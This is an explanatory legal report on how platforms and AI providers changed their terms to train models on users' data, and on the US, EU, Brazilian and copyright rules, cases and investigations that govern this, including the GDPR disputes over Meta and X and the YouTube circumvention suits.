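| Google, July 2023 | Public information trains "language models" | Public information trains "AI models", including its chatbot | On | Edit to privacy policy | Kept |
| Zoom, August 2023 | Licence for "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training" | No training on calls, chats or attachments | Off | Blog post | March clause withdrawn |
| Adobe, June 2024 | Access by "automated and manual methods" | "Will not" train generative AI, except on Adobe Stock | Off, except for Stock | Compulsory pop-up, then blog posts | Clause rewritten |
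| LinkedIn, September 2024, US | No express mention of training generative AI | Members' data and posts may train it | On, with opt-out | None before training began | Kept |
| X, November 2024 | User licence did not mention AI | Licence includes training AI models | On, with opt-out setting | Posted about a month ahead | Kept |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Trained on chats only if users switched this on | May train on chats unless users switch it off | On, with opt-out | Email | Kept |
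| LinkedIn, November 2025, EU, UK and others | Members there excluded from training | Members there included | On, with opt-out | Announced in September | Kept |
| Meta, December 2025, outside the EU, UK and South Korea | Developing its AI not a listed purpose | Posts and AI chats may help develop its AI | On, no opt-out | Email, app and press release | Kept |
| X, January 2026 | "Content" did not expressly include AI chats | Users' content includes AI prompts and outputs | On | Posted in advance | Kept |
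| Starlink, January 2026 | No express training purpose | Personal data used "to train" AI models | On, with opt-out for outside partners | Edit to privacy policy | Kept |

Google changed only eight words, according to Tan. The change concerned public information, so it affected even people who had never used a Google product.

X made its change in stages. In September 2023 it added a sentence about AI to its privacy policy, which covers personal data. In November 2024 it added AI training to the licence users grant it. The January 2026 terms count what people type into X's AI tools, and the answers they get, as users' content, so the licence appears to cover those too. The agreement that gives X these rights also forbids outsiders to scrape the site.

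LinkedIn began training on American members' data before updating its privacy policy. According to Naidu's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (2026), the company told members in advance and let them opt out when it extended the practice to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong in late 2025. Naidu attributes such regional differences to regulation and how strictly each country enforces it.

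Anthropic previously trained on conversations with its Claude chatbot only when users opted in. Under the new policy, it may train on them until a user opts out. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that, even after a user opts out, Anthropic may process conversations that it flags for safety review or that users report. Anthropic emailed its users about the change, which makes it one of the better announced changes in the table.

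Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, went further in its January 2026 policy by letting "third-party collaborators" train AI models on customers' data, according to Open Terms Archive's *Memos* (2026). The policy does not define these collaborators, but customers can opt out. Starlink also deleted a statement that it was not knowingly selling user information. Less than three weeks later, the messaging service Telegram added a ban on collecting its data to train AI.

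Zoom and Adobe may have backed down because their customers were unusually able to harm their business. Many of these customers pay by subscription, handle other people's confidential material and can switch to a competing product. Someone who leaves LinkedIn, by contrast, loses access to contacts who stay. This explanation does not fit every case, since many of Anthropic's users also pay and have alternatives. Anthropic's opt-out may have reduced some of the anger by giving the users most likely to complain an easier remedy than leaving.

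### What US law requires

European data protection law puts stricter limits on these changes. In the United States, the main warning came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC wrote in February 2024 that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

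Suppose Tradetalk, the invented plumbing forum, promises to use members' private messages only to deliver them. In January Ana messages another plumber about a customer's bathroom. In March Tradetalk edits its policy to allow AI training without telling anyone. Training on Ana's January message is the sort of conduct the FTC warned about, because Tradetalk had promised to use that message only for delivery. The warning would hardly apply if Tradetalk instead emailed its members about the change and trained only on messages they sent afterward. It would also do little to protect Ana's public posts if Tradetalk had never promised to limit how it used them.

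It is harder to judge a company that gives clear notice but also wants to train on old messages. Loeb & Loeb (2024) read the FTC's rules as requiring affirmative consent for any important retroactive change, so users' silence would not be enough. The firm also noted that the agency has favoured making companies delete data as a penalty. The FTC's own blog post is more cautious about AI training, using the words "may be", and it does not bind courts.

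The agency relied on two of its earlier cases. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, of changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them. In 2023 it made a similar accusation against a genetic testing company. Both cases concerned sharing data with outside companies, so a company that trains only its own models would probably argue that its situation is different.

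The FTC said it would bring more cases, but it does not appear to have since brought one over a quietly added training clause. Naidu reports that after Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads to show them, 36 civil society groups asked the FTC to treat the practice as unfair and deceptive.

Whether users agreed to the new terms at all is a separate question under contract law. Katie Gardner, a lawyer at Gunderson Dettmer, told VentureBeat that companies must notify users of important changes if they want to enforce them. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a telephone customer to terms that his provider had posted on its website without telling him, although he had kept using the service for four years. Continued use is much better evidence of agreement when the company can show that the user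 received notice and knew that continuing to use the service meant accepting the new terms.

Adobe did better than Zoom by this standard, even though its pop-up caused the outcry, because every customer who kept working had clicked to accept. Zoom's March edit would have been harder to enforce against a customer who never saw it. An email like Anthropic's falls between the two.

A failed amendment does not necessarily stop the training. Gardner thought that many updates only spell out what the old terms already allowed, and that Zoom's was probably one of them. If she is right, some companies got their training rights years ago through broad permissions to improve their products. A company without such permission could still argue that its training is fair use, though that would not be a defense to a complaint that it broke a privacy promise.

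### How often platforms tell their users

Most evidence about how companies notify users of changes to their terms comes from individual scandals. Open Terms Archive, a project that stores and compares successive versions of companies' terms, has tried to be more systematic. Its *Study* (2026) looked at policy changes by YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in the United States, mostly from the last five months of 2025. The researchers used the stored versions to find changes, then searched news reports, company announcements and user forums for the notices. They recorded when and how each platform announced a change, and whether users could refuse it.

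The annex lists 14 changes on various subjects. Platforms emailed users about four of them and offered an opt-out for two, both at LinkedIn. Facebook gave ten weeks' notice, through email, the app and a press release, that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising, but it offered no way to refuse. LinkedIn offered an opt-out from training on its American members' data, but the researchers found no announcement of the change, even in the policy document.

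These numbers are too small to rank the platforms, and the researchers chose the examples to build a classification, not to measure how common each practice is. They could not date LinkedIn's training change, which seems to have begun the year before the period they studied. They also put a YouTube change in the category for at least 30 days' notice, although the dates they give are 15 days apart. Their main finding, that platforms often warn users about a big change but rarely let them decline it, does not depend on these details.

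### The terms of six AI services

AI companies also collect training data from their own users, in the form of questions, uploaded files and the answers their models give. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of an EU consumer. They saved 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and prepared 59 questions on matters such as training, liability and rights over outputs. Two people answered the questions separately for each service, and a colleague experienced with legal terms worked with them to settle all 86 disagreements.

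All the providers except Google stated in their terms that they trained on users' inputs and outputs unless the user opted out. The same terms applied to paying customers. Earlier research had found the same training and opt-out in Google's privacy policy, which the researchers excluded because Google's terms did not incorporate it. Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on a conversation even after an opt-out if the user rated an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

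Pandit and colleagues think some of these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. They accept that companies could train on people's conversations in exchange for a free service, but argue that this does not justify training on paying users' conversations and leaving those users to find the setting that stops it. However, they studied only the contracts, not what users see on screen, where a company might explain the choice more clearly.

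### Clauses on model outputs

The same study found that five of the six providers forbid users to train models on the services' outputs. Only DeepSeek allows it. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for 5,000 questions and answers about plumbing and uses them to train a small model for apprentices. The provider's terms could prohibit this, even though the provider may be training on her questions. Pandit and colleagues object that the providers make users liable for outputs but restrict how users can use those outputs, with no exception for hobbyists or other non-commercial users.

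The restriction is clearly meant to stop competitors from collecting a strong model's answers and training a cheaper model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's clause, for example, is aimed at models that compete with its own.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that such clauses are hard to enforce. American copyright requires a human author, so most of what a chatbot writes belongs to nobody. Providers also usually assign users whatever rights in the output exist. That leaves a provider with little or nothing to license, so its claim depends on the contract alone. But a contract that stops people from copying unprotected text is open to the preemption argument that defeated X.

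The contract also does not bind people who never signed it. If Ana publishes her 5,000 answers, a stranger can download and train on them without opening an account with the provider. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be even less likely to enforce clauses against competition than clauses against harmful uses, because clauses against competition restrict rivals without protecting the public. When they wrote in 2024, AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or a court order.

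Providers have some good replies. They can usually prove that a developer agreed to their terms, because requesting answers in bulk requires an account, and the reasoning in *ProCD* supports enforcing a promise between two parties even over uncopyrightable material. They can also argue that X tried to restrict copying of posts that other people had written and published, whereas a chatbot's answer does not exist until the provider's computers generate it at the customer's request. A ban on training could then look more like a condition of service than a substitute for copyright, though this argument is weaker once the answers are on the open web.

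A provider that catches a customer collecting answers can also close the account without going to court. This can stop a developer that still needs millions of answers. A determined developer may open new accounts under other names, as LinkedIn's scrapers allegedly did, but those false accounts would give the provider a claim about access that does not depend on who owns the answers. A provider would find it much harder to act against someone who trains on answers that other users have already published.

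## Meta and X in Europe and Brazil: whether a notice can replace consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires a company that trains AI on its users' posts to have a legal ground for using their personal data, which means any information about an identifiable living person. This requirement applies in addition to contract law, and a company does not meet it just because users accepted its user agreement.

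Ana's post about the leak is personal data if Tradetalk can link it to her. If she names her customer and adds a photograph of his bathroom, the post also contains his personal data, and he has never agreed to anything on Tradetalk.

### Contract, consent and legitimate interests

The GDPR lists six grounds, and three of them could plausibly cover commercial AI training.

The contract ground covers what a company must do to perform its contract with a person. Tradetalk has to store Ana's post to show it to other plumbers, but it can run a forum without training a model. In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the EU's Court of Justice held that the use of personal data must be objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose, so a clause permitting training in Tradetalk's terms would not make training necessary.

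Consent has to be a free, specific and informed choice that the person makes through a clear action. The company must keep the request separate from its other terms and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. A clause in a user agreement fails this test because Ana cannot use the forum while refusing the training. If she keeps posting after the terms change, she has not taken a clear action to consent. A pre-ticked box does not count either. *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Cologne court barred Snap from using pre-ticked consent boxes for advertising.

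Ana's user licence still gives Tradetalk permission under copyright law, but it does not settle whether Tradetalk may use Ana's personal data under data protection law.

That leaves legitimate interests, the legal ground Meta relies on. It lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate reason and needs the data, and if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Those people also have a right to object, which works roughly like an opt-out.

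### The three-step test and a public post

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how to apply this ground to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion does not rank the grounds, so a company need not try consent first.

The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board gives developing a chatbot as an example. It adds that an interest contrary to other law cannot be legitimate, and mentions intellectual property infringement as one consideration. Losing a copyright case could therefore also weaken a scraper's data protection argument.

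The regulator next considers necessity, asking whether the training would achieve the company's purpose and whether the company could achieve it just as well with less personal data, or with none. A platform's direct contact with its users may count against it here, because it could ask them first, as Tradetalk could ask Ana with one message. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice pointed out that the association could have asked the members first. The Board cites that reasoning but cautions that the case concerned disclosure to outsiders.

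Finally, the regulator weighs the company's interest against those of the people in the data. Ana's advice about tiles reveals little about her, but a post about debt or illness could harm her if a model repeated it. The regulator also considers what she could reasonably expect, which depends on whether the post was public, what privacy settings the site offered and whether she gave the post to the company herself. The Board says mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean people can reasonably expect it.

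If the balance seems to favour the individual, the company can add safeguards, which count only if they go beyond its existing legal duties. One is an unconditional opt-out. The GDPR's ordinary right to object is weaker, because people must give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The company can also wait between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to act.

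The Board left it to the national regulators to approve or reject companies' plans, and those regulators had not yet reached a common position.

### Meta's first notice and the pause

Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads its supervision. In March 2024 Meta told the Commission that it planned to train its language model on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Meta notified users and gave them a form to object. In a press release of 10 June it said training would begin on 26 June.

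By then noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had filed complaints in 11 European countries. It argued that Meta should ask people to opt in, and that an objection form wrongly left the work to users. It also relied on a 2023 ruling about advertising, in which the Court of Justice refused to let Meta's commercial interests override its users' interests.

Meta paused the plan in June. GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern* describes the pause as an enforcement measure, but according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the regulator raised concerns and Meta then said it would pause. In September the regulator asked the Board for the opinion, which came out in December.

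Meta returned with a revised plan, and the Commission made further recommendations after hearing from other European regulators. Meta gave users longer notice, simplified the objection form and made it available inside its apps. It also added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and to filter the model's answers. On 14 April 2025, it announced that training would start on 27 May.

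The Data Protection Commission did not formally approve the plan. It supervises new products mostly through voluntary talks before launch, which its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) distinguishes from formal inquiries. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran quotes the Commission's warning that such talks give no company "carte blanche or advance approval". The Commission told Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working. LinkedIn took the same approach in November 2025, also without regulatory approval, according to LexisNexis (2025).

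Some critics think the regulators were too slow. Arnal, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, contrasts the EU with the United Kingdom, which has broadly the same law but let Meta proceed much sooner. The pause delayed Meta by eleven months. It also led to a form that people could find and use, which the Cologne court later gave a lot of weight.

### Why the Cologne court refused to stop Meta

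Two weeks before the launch, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The organisation argued that the matter was urgent because data is hard to retrieve once a model has learned from it, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The court heard the case on 22 May 2025 and refused the injunction the next day. Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment.

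The court found Meta's interest specific enough. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that could hold conversations, help plan a holiday, draft text and take account of regional habits. The consumer group argued that Meta could instead use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's conversations with its AI, but the court saw no reliable alternative that would work as well. It also did not require Meta to prove that it needed each individual post, since no developer could do that.

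In balancing the interests, the court gave weight to several safeguards. Meta used only posts from adults' accounts that were already public and could be found through a search engine. It removed some identifying details and broke the data up. Users could switch all their Facebook posts from public to private with one setting, or keep them public and object to the training. The court thought that about six weeks was long enough to decide. The consumer group described users who had struggled with the objection form, but the judges believed Meta's sworn statement that the form worked apart from ordinary errors.

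The court held that users could reasonably expect their posts to be used for AI training only if they posted them on or after 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to begin. Meta had withdrawn that plan, but the court thought its intentions were clear from that date. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta locally, would have preferred a cutoff of 27 May 2025.

A company can therefore create the expectation by announcing its plans. This is in tension with the Board's opinion that telling people about a use is not enough to make it expected. The court did have more evidence than a line in a privacy policy, because the plan had received wide publicity and users had received individual notices. Still, if an announcement can determine what people expect, the expectations test gives them little protection against a company that announces its plans clearly.

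The judges counted Meta's ban on scraping against it when they considered the older posts, because users whose network protected their accounts from scrapers had less reason to think their posts would end up in an AI model. They also rejected Meta's evidence that other AI companies scraped the web, because a possibly abusive industry habit does not determine what people may expect.

Even so, Meta could train on posts from before June 2024. The court held that the right to object protected the users who wrote them well enough, and it gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU's AI Act is meant to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. That second reason is weak because the same passage in the Act could support almost any AI company in almost any balancing exercise.

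### People who cannot object

The form lets Ana object, but her customer has no way to keep his name and bathroom out of the training data if she leaves her post public and does not use it. The court acknowledged this, and also noted that schools, kindergartens and companies could not object on behalf of their pages and that adults post photographs of children. It accepted the intrusion because a fact that appears only once in a huge training corpus is unlikely to resurface in a model's answers.

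The GDPR gives special protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters. If Ana writes that she fitted grab rails because her customer uses a wheelchair, her post contains health data about him. The law generally forbids using such data without explicit consent or another exception. The exception for things that people have plainly made public themselves does not apply, because Ana wrote the post, not the customer. The Court of Justice has also held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the ban if the company cannot separate it out when collecting the data.

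The Cologne judges avoided this result by holding that, where a developer does not seek out sensitive data, the ban applies only after the person asks for removal. They borrowed this rule from a 2019 ruling on search engines. But a search engine can remove a link, whereas Meta can only leave the data out of later training runs and let its effect on the model fade. A customer who never learns about the post also cannot ask for its removal. The judges said this question might need to be referred to the Court of Justice in full proceedings, and this part of the judgment seems the most likely to fail there.

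The consumer group also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training set. The court held that "combining" means linking data about the same person, as in an advertising profile. It acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, arguing that pooling data from several services gives a platform the kind of advantage the act is meant to limit.

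The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) sees useful points in the judgment for any company that wants to train on customers' data. There is reason for some caution in relying on it, because the court made only a summary assessment, in which Meta had to show that its facts were more likely true than not. Digital Policy Alert also notes that the ruling is final only for the expedited case.

### Brazil's suspension

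Brazil has a similar data protection law, and Meta's new privacy policy took effect there in June 2024. Instead of relying on a voluntary pause, the national data protection authority (ANPD) ordered Meta on 2 July to stop using personal data for AI training, and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta disobeyed. It said Meta had probably relied on the wrong legal ground, explained its plans poorly, made it too hard to object, and failed to protect children's data properly.

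The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude data from the accounts of people under 18. Although Brazil used a formal order and Ireland used persuasion, the outcome was much the same in both countries. Meta could train without asking for consent if it notified people more clearly and made it easier to refuse.

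### X, Grok and the limits of notice

X began training Grok, its chatbot, on Europeans' public posts before it dealt with the regulator. In August 2024 the Irish regulator applied to the High Court in Dublin for an order against X over this use, a step that Mason Hayes & Curran call unprecedented. X gave the court a binding undertaking to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it agreed to keep to this permanently, and the case ended without a ruling on whether X had a valid ground for using the posts.

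The undertaking did not cover later posts. In the spring of 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among the year's new inquiries. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision yet.

A newer dispute concerns people who may not use X. X had been training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, gathered about other people while working for its users. The Irish regulator asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites Politico.

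On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission went further in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies had planned to train on private messages that their agents could read once a user connected an email or messaging account. The commission said that training on private communications is "not compliant with the GDPR", and the companies promised not to do it.

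Suppose Ana connects an agent to her email. She can read a notice and agree to it, but the customers who write to her will never see it. A customer she names in a public post won't see it either, but the Cologne court allowed training on such posts largely because the information was already public, which private messages are not. In the regulator's view, then, better notices and forms can make it lawful to train on public posts, but not on private correspondence.

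### Why notice is harder for a scraper

The table compares a platform with a developer that scrapes the same public posts.

| Ground | Platform training on its users' posts | Outside scraper |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Has a contract with users, but rarely needs to train in order to perform it | Has no contract with most of the authors |
| Consent | Can ask every user on screen, but must treat silence as a refusal | Usually has no way to ask |
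| Legitimate interests | Can notify users and give them an objection form before training | Can claim the ground, but must find other ways to inform and protect people |

A scraper may know Ana only as a user name on a page. The GDPR still requires the scraper to tell her that it holds her data, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The Board wants regulators to apply this exception strictly. The Cologne court said that scraping would intrude on people considerably more than Meta's plan, because Meta's safeguards would not apply.

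As substitutes, the Board suggests that a scraper avoid sensitive websites, limit the period from which it collects data, and let people register on an opt-out list before collection starts. It also suggests excluding websites that clearly object to scraping, for example through robots.txt. This gives a platform's refusal some force in data protection law, even against a scraper that never accepted the platform's terms. A developer that ignores the refusal does not automatically break the GDPR, but it loses a safeguard that could have helped it in the balancing test.

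These duties are hard for an open developer to meet. If Ana objects after the developer has published its corpus, it can delete her post from its own copy but not from other people's copies. Regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully used data, or even the whole dataset or the model. The Board also expects companies that deploy someone else's model to check whether its developer obtained the data lawfully, which may make them wary of a model trained on scraped posts.

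Openness does have one advantage. When a developer publishes details of its datasets and how it chose them, the Board counts that as a safeguard. Ana can search a public corpus for her name, but she has to trust Meta that her objection worked.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a broad revision of the EU's digital rules in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). One part would add a provision on AI training to the GDPR. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under the Council's version, companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) notes that many developers already rely on this ground, so the amendment would mostly settle a dispute over whether the law allows this.

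None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October, and Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a text. The member states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so developers could not avoid the rules by arguing that less data counts as personal.

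The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who presented the agreement, said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy". The campaign group noyb calls the same change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Other organisations have called it a blanket permission. That description seems too strong if the final text keeps the link to legitimate interests, because a company would still have to show that people's own interests do not outweigh its reasons for training. But regulators would find it much harder to argue that ordinary AI training fails the test altogether.

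Platforms and scrapers could both cite the amendment, but how much it helped each would depend on its conditions. The Commission's draft included an unconditional right to object, which a platform like Meta could probably provide through a form much like its current one. A scraper would have to offer the same right to people who do not know it has their posts.

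## YouTube: Google's training rights and the ban on rivals

Meta and X train AI models on their users' posts but forbid outsiders from copying those posts. Google has a similar arrangement on YouTube, where the outsiders include its main competitors in AI. The European Commission is investigating whether this breaks competition law. In the United States, video creators have sued at least eight companies, accusing them of copying YouTube videos despite the ban.

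### What YouTube's terms allow

Suppose Ana films herself repairing the leak behind the tiled wall and uploads the video. Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), she still owns the video but gives YouTube a free licence to use it "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business". The affiliates are the other companies in the Alphabet group, to which Google belongs.

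The licence does not mention AI. California law governs the terms, so a court might read any ambiguity against YouTube, as Judge Chen did against Meta. Ana could argue that "business" is too vague to cover training, but this argument looks weak because developing AI models is plainly part of Google's business.

If Ana deletes the video, YouTube's licence continues for a "commercially reasonable" time, whereas Reddit's is perpetual. But YouTube may keep a copy on its servers as long as it does not display, distribute or perform it. The terms do not specify whether YouTube may train on that copy.

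Outsiders may watch videos for personal, non-commercial purposes, but they may not visit the site "using any automated means (such as robots, botnets or scrapers)". Search engines that follow YouTube's robots.txt file are exempt, and so is anyone with YouTube's written permission. Other clauses forbid unauthorised downloading and interference with features that restrict copying. Ana's permission alone would not entitle an AI developer to take her video from YouTube.

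Meta lost because its ban covered only people who were logged in. YouTube's terms treat browsing without an account as a way of using the site, and they still apply to someone who loses an account and keeps watching. But YouTube would have to prove that a logged-out visitor agreed to the terms, and a scraper could still argue that copyright law overrides the ban, as Bright Data did against X. YouTube's clause against harvesting names or faces might be easier to enforce, because Judge Alsup did not rule out claims that protect privacy, though YouTube can waive that clause without asking the people whose faces appear.

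### The setting for outside companies

Since December 2024, creators have been able to let other companies train on their videos. Tubefilter's *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024) reported that 18 companies were listed at launch. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* named OpenAI, Meta, Apple and Nvidia among them. A creator can choose companies one by one or approve all companies, including those not on the list.

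The setting is off by default, according to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*. Even when a creator turns it on, YouTube may share a video only if every other rights holder has also agreed. YouTube does not arrange payment, and it warns that it cannot control what the companies do with the videos.

Creators therefore have little reason to turn the setting on unless they want to help a particular developer or have arranged their own payment. YouTube does not appear to have published how many have turned it on. Google's *Video trainability* describes a public interface that shows whether a given video is available for training, so researchers could estimate the number by checking a random sample.

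The setting does not apply to Google. If Ana uploads her video and does nothing else, Google may train on it but OpenAI may not. If a song is playing in the background, YouTube will share the video with OpenAI only if the song's owner also agrees, while Google relies on Ana's assurance that she had the right to upload it. If she was wrong, Google has no licence for the song, but it already has the file.

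### The European Commission's investigation

The Commission opened its investigation on 9 December 2025, according to The Irish Times' *EU opens investigation into Google's use of online content for AI models* (2025). The investigation covers content from web publishers as well as YouTube.

Google uses publishers' pages to write AI Overviews and to answer questions in AI Mode, a chatbot-like part of its search engine. The Commission suspects that publishers are not paid appropriately and cannot refuse this use without losing their place in Google Search. Reddit has a similar problem despite its paid licence.

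The European Commission objects that creators must let Google train on their videos in order to upload them to YouTube, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from doing the same. *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* states that Google "does not remunerate YouTube content creators for their content". But YouTube shares advertising revenue with many creators, so the Commission presumably means only that Google pays them nothing for training.

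Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The Commission has to define a market and show that Google dominates it. Because dominance itself is lawful, the Commission must also show that Google abused that position. Google can still defend its conduct with an objective justification.

The first part should be easier for search, where the Commission already found Google dominant in its 2017 decision on shopping results. LexisNexis reported that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, described the publishers' case in terms of Google's dominance "as a search engine". For creators, much depends on whether TikTok and Instagram are real alternatives to YouTube. Ana could post a one-minute clip on any of them, but someone who earns a living from hour-long videos may have no comparable alternative.

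The Commission has two theories of abuse, and each would need different evidence.

One concern is that Google imposes unfair terms on creators and publishers. Article 102 lists "unfair trading conditions" as an example of abuse. In a 1974 case about SABAM, a Belgian society that managed authors' and composers' copyrights, the EU's Court of Justice said that a dominant body could abuse its position by taking more rights from its members than its work required. Creators could make a similar argument, since YouTube can store and stream a video without training a video generator on it. Google could answer that creators get free hosting, an audience and often a share of the advertising revenue, and that the licence is part of the bargain. The Commission would then have to explain what "appropriate compensation" means for a single video in a training corpus of many millions.

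The other theory is that Google gives itself privileged access and so disadvantages rival developers. European law limits when a company must share what it has built. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a dominant newspaper publisher did not have to deliver a rival's paper unless its delivery network was indispensable to the rival. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the court relaxed this rule for platforms that their owners had designed for outside companies to use. YouTube invites outsiders to upload videos but not to download them in bulk. Google could also point out that developers can buy video elsewhere or directly approach creators, whose licence to YouTube is not exclusive.

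The Commission might do better to argue that Google discriminates by requiring creators to let it train on their videos while making its rivals seek permission. In its antitrust claims, which never reached trial, Bright Data similarly accused X of reserving public posts for its sister company xAI.

Google responded that the case risked stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever. Competition among AI developers is relevant to whether Google's access to YouTube has harmed its rivals, but less relevant to whether publishers can do without Google Search or creators without YouTube.

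The two theories also suggest different remedies. Creators want the power to refuse training and to be paid for it, while rival developers want access to the videos. If the Commission made Google share YouTube videos with all developers, creators would have even less control. Applying the third-party setting to Google would help both groups to some extent. Google would have to ask creators for permission on the same terms as OpenAI, which would remove its advantage, but its rivals would not get any more videos.

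The Commission has no legal deadline to finish the investigation. While the investigation continues, national competition authorities cannot apply EU competition rules to the same conduct.

### Why creators are suing over circumvention

Ted Entertainment, which runs the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, and two makers of golf videos have jointly brought most of the American suits. They sued Amazon, OpenAI and Apple on 3 April 2026, according to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* (2026). They have also sued Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and Snap, and another creator, David Gardner, has sued the video-generation company Runway AI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *DMCA anti-circumvention*). All these suits are proposed class actions on behalf of other creators.

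The creators rely on section 1201, the anti-circumvention rule that Reddit used against SerpApi. An infringement claim would be harder to bring for a large class, because American authors generally have to register a work with the Copyright Office before suing, and few people register YouTube videos. Courts have generally not required registration for circumvention claims. The statute provides damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If every download counts separately, a company that copied a million videos would owe at least $200 million. The creators can also argue that the company is liable for circumvention even if the training was fair use.

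Their theory depends on how YouTube delivers a video to a viewer. Each video has a visible address for its page and a hidden one for its media file. YouTube scrambles the hidden address with a "rolling cipher", a code that changes periodically, but free tools such as YT-DLP can still find the file and save it.

Section 1201 forbids bypassing an access control but does not forbid bypassing a measure that only prevents copying. Nvidia argues that Congress left this gap because of concerns about fair use. The AI companies say the cipher cannot control access to videos that anyone may watch for free. Amazon argues in its *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the creators' concession that their videos are public defeats their claim. Snap argued that the dispute concerned bulk copying, not access, according to MLex's *Snap files reply in support of dismissing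 US DMCA case* (2026).

### What the judges have said about the cipher

Record companies sued Suno, an AI music generator, which said during the case that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with YT-DLP and a similar tool. In August 2026, Judge Saylor allowed the companies to add a circumvention claim (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*).

Saylor compared the cipher to the encryption on DVDs. A person who buys a disc may watch the film on a licensed player, but courts have held that decrypting the disc with other software is circumvention. The encryption controls access because viewers ordinarily have to go through an approved process. Free streaming does not change this reasoning. Saylor pointed out that DVD encryption would still control access if studios gave away a player with every disc.

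Suno relied on *Lexmark* (2004), in which anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read its software directly from the printer's memory. The appeals court said that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house when the front door has no lock. Saylor thought *Lexmark* would help Suno only if people could reach YouTube's files without encountering the cipher. If YouTube's own player has to unscramble the address every time someone watches a video, ordinary viewing also depends on getting past the cipher, even though the player does this for the viewer.

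Suno may have a better argument based on how the tools work. Entering a website with a borrowed password is not circumvention under section 1201, because the intruder uses the access control as its owner designed it to be used. If YT-DLP follows the same steps as an ordinary browser, using instructions that YouTube sends to every visitor, Suno could argue that it did much the same. The record companies would answer that YouTube gives those instructions to its player, just as film studios give decryption keys only to licensed players. Saylor left this question for trial or a later motion, noting that the tools might fall "in a gray area".

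In a similar case against the music generator Udio, Judge Hellerstein also said he needed more facts to classify the cipher (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). He noted that an appeal involving Yout, a service for downloading from YouTube, was pending before the Second Circuit. A decision there would bind the New York judges hearing the Udio and Runway cases.

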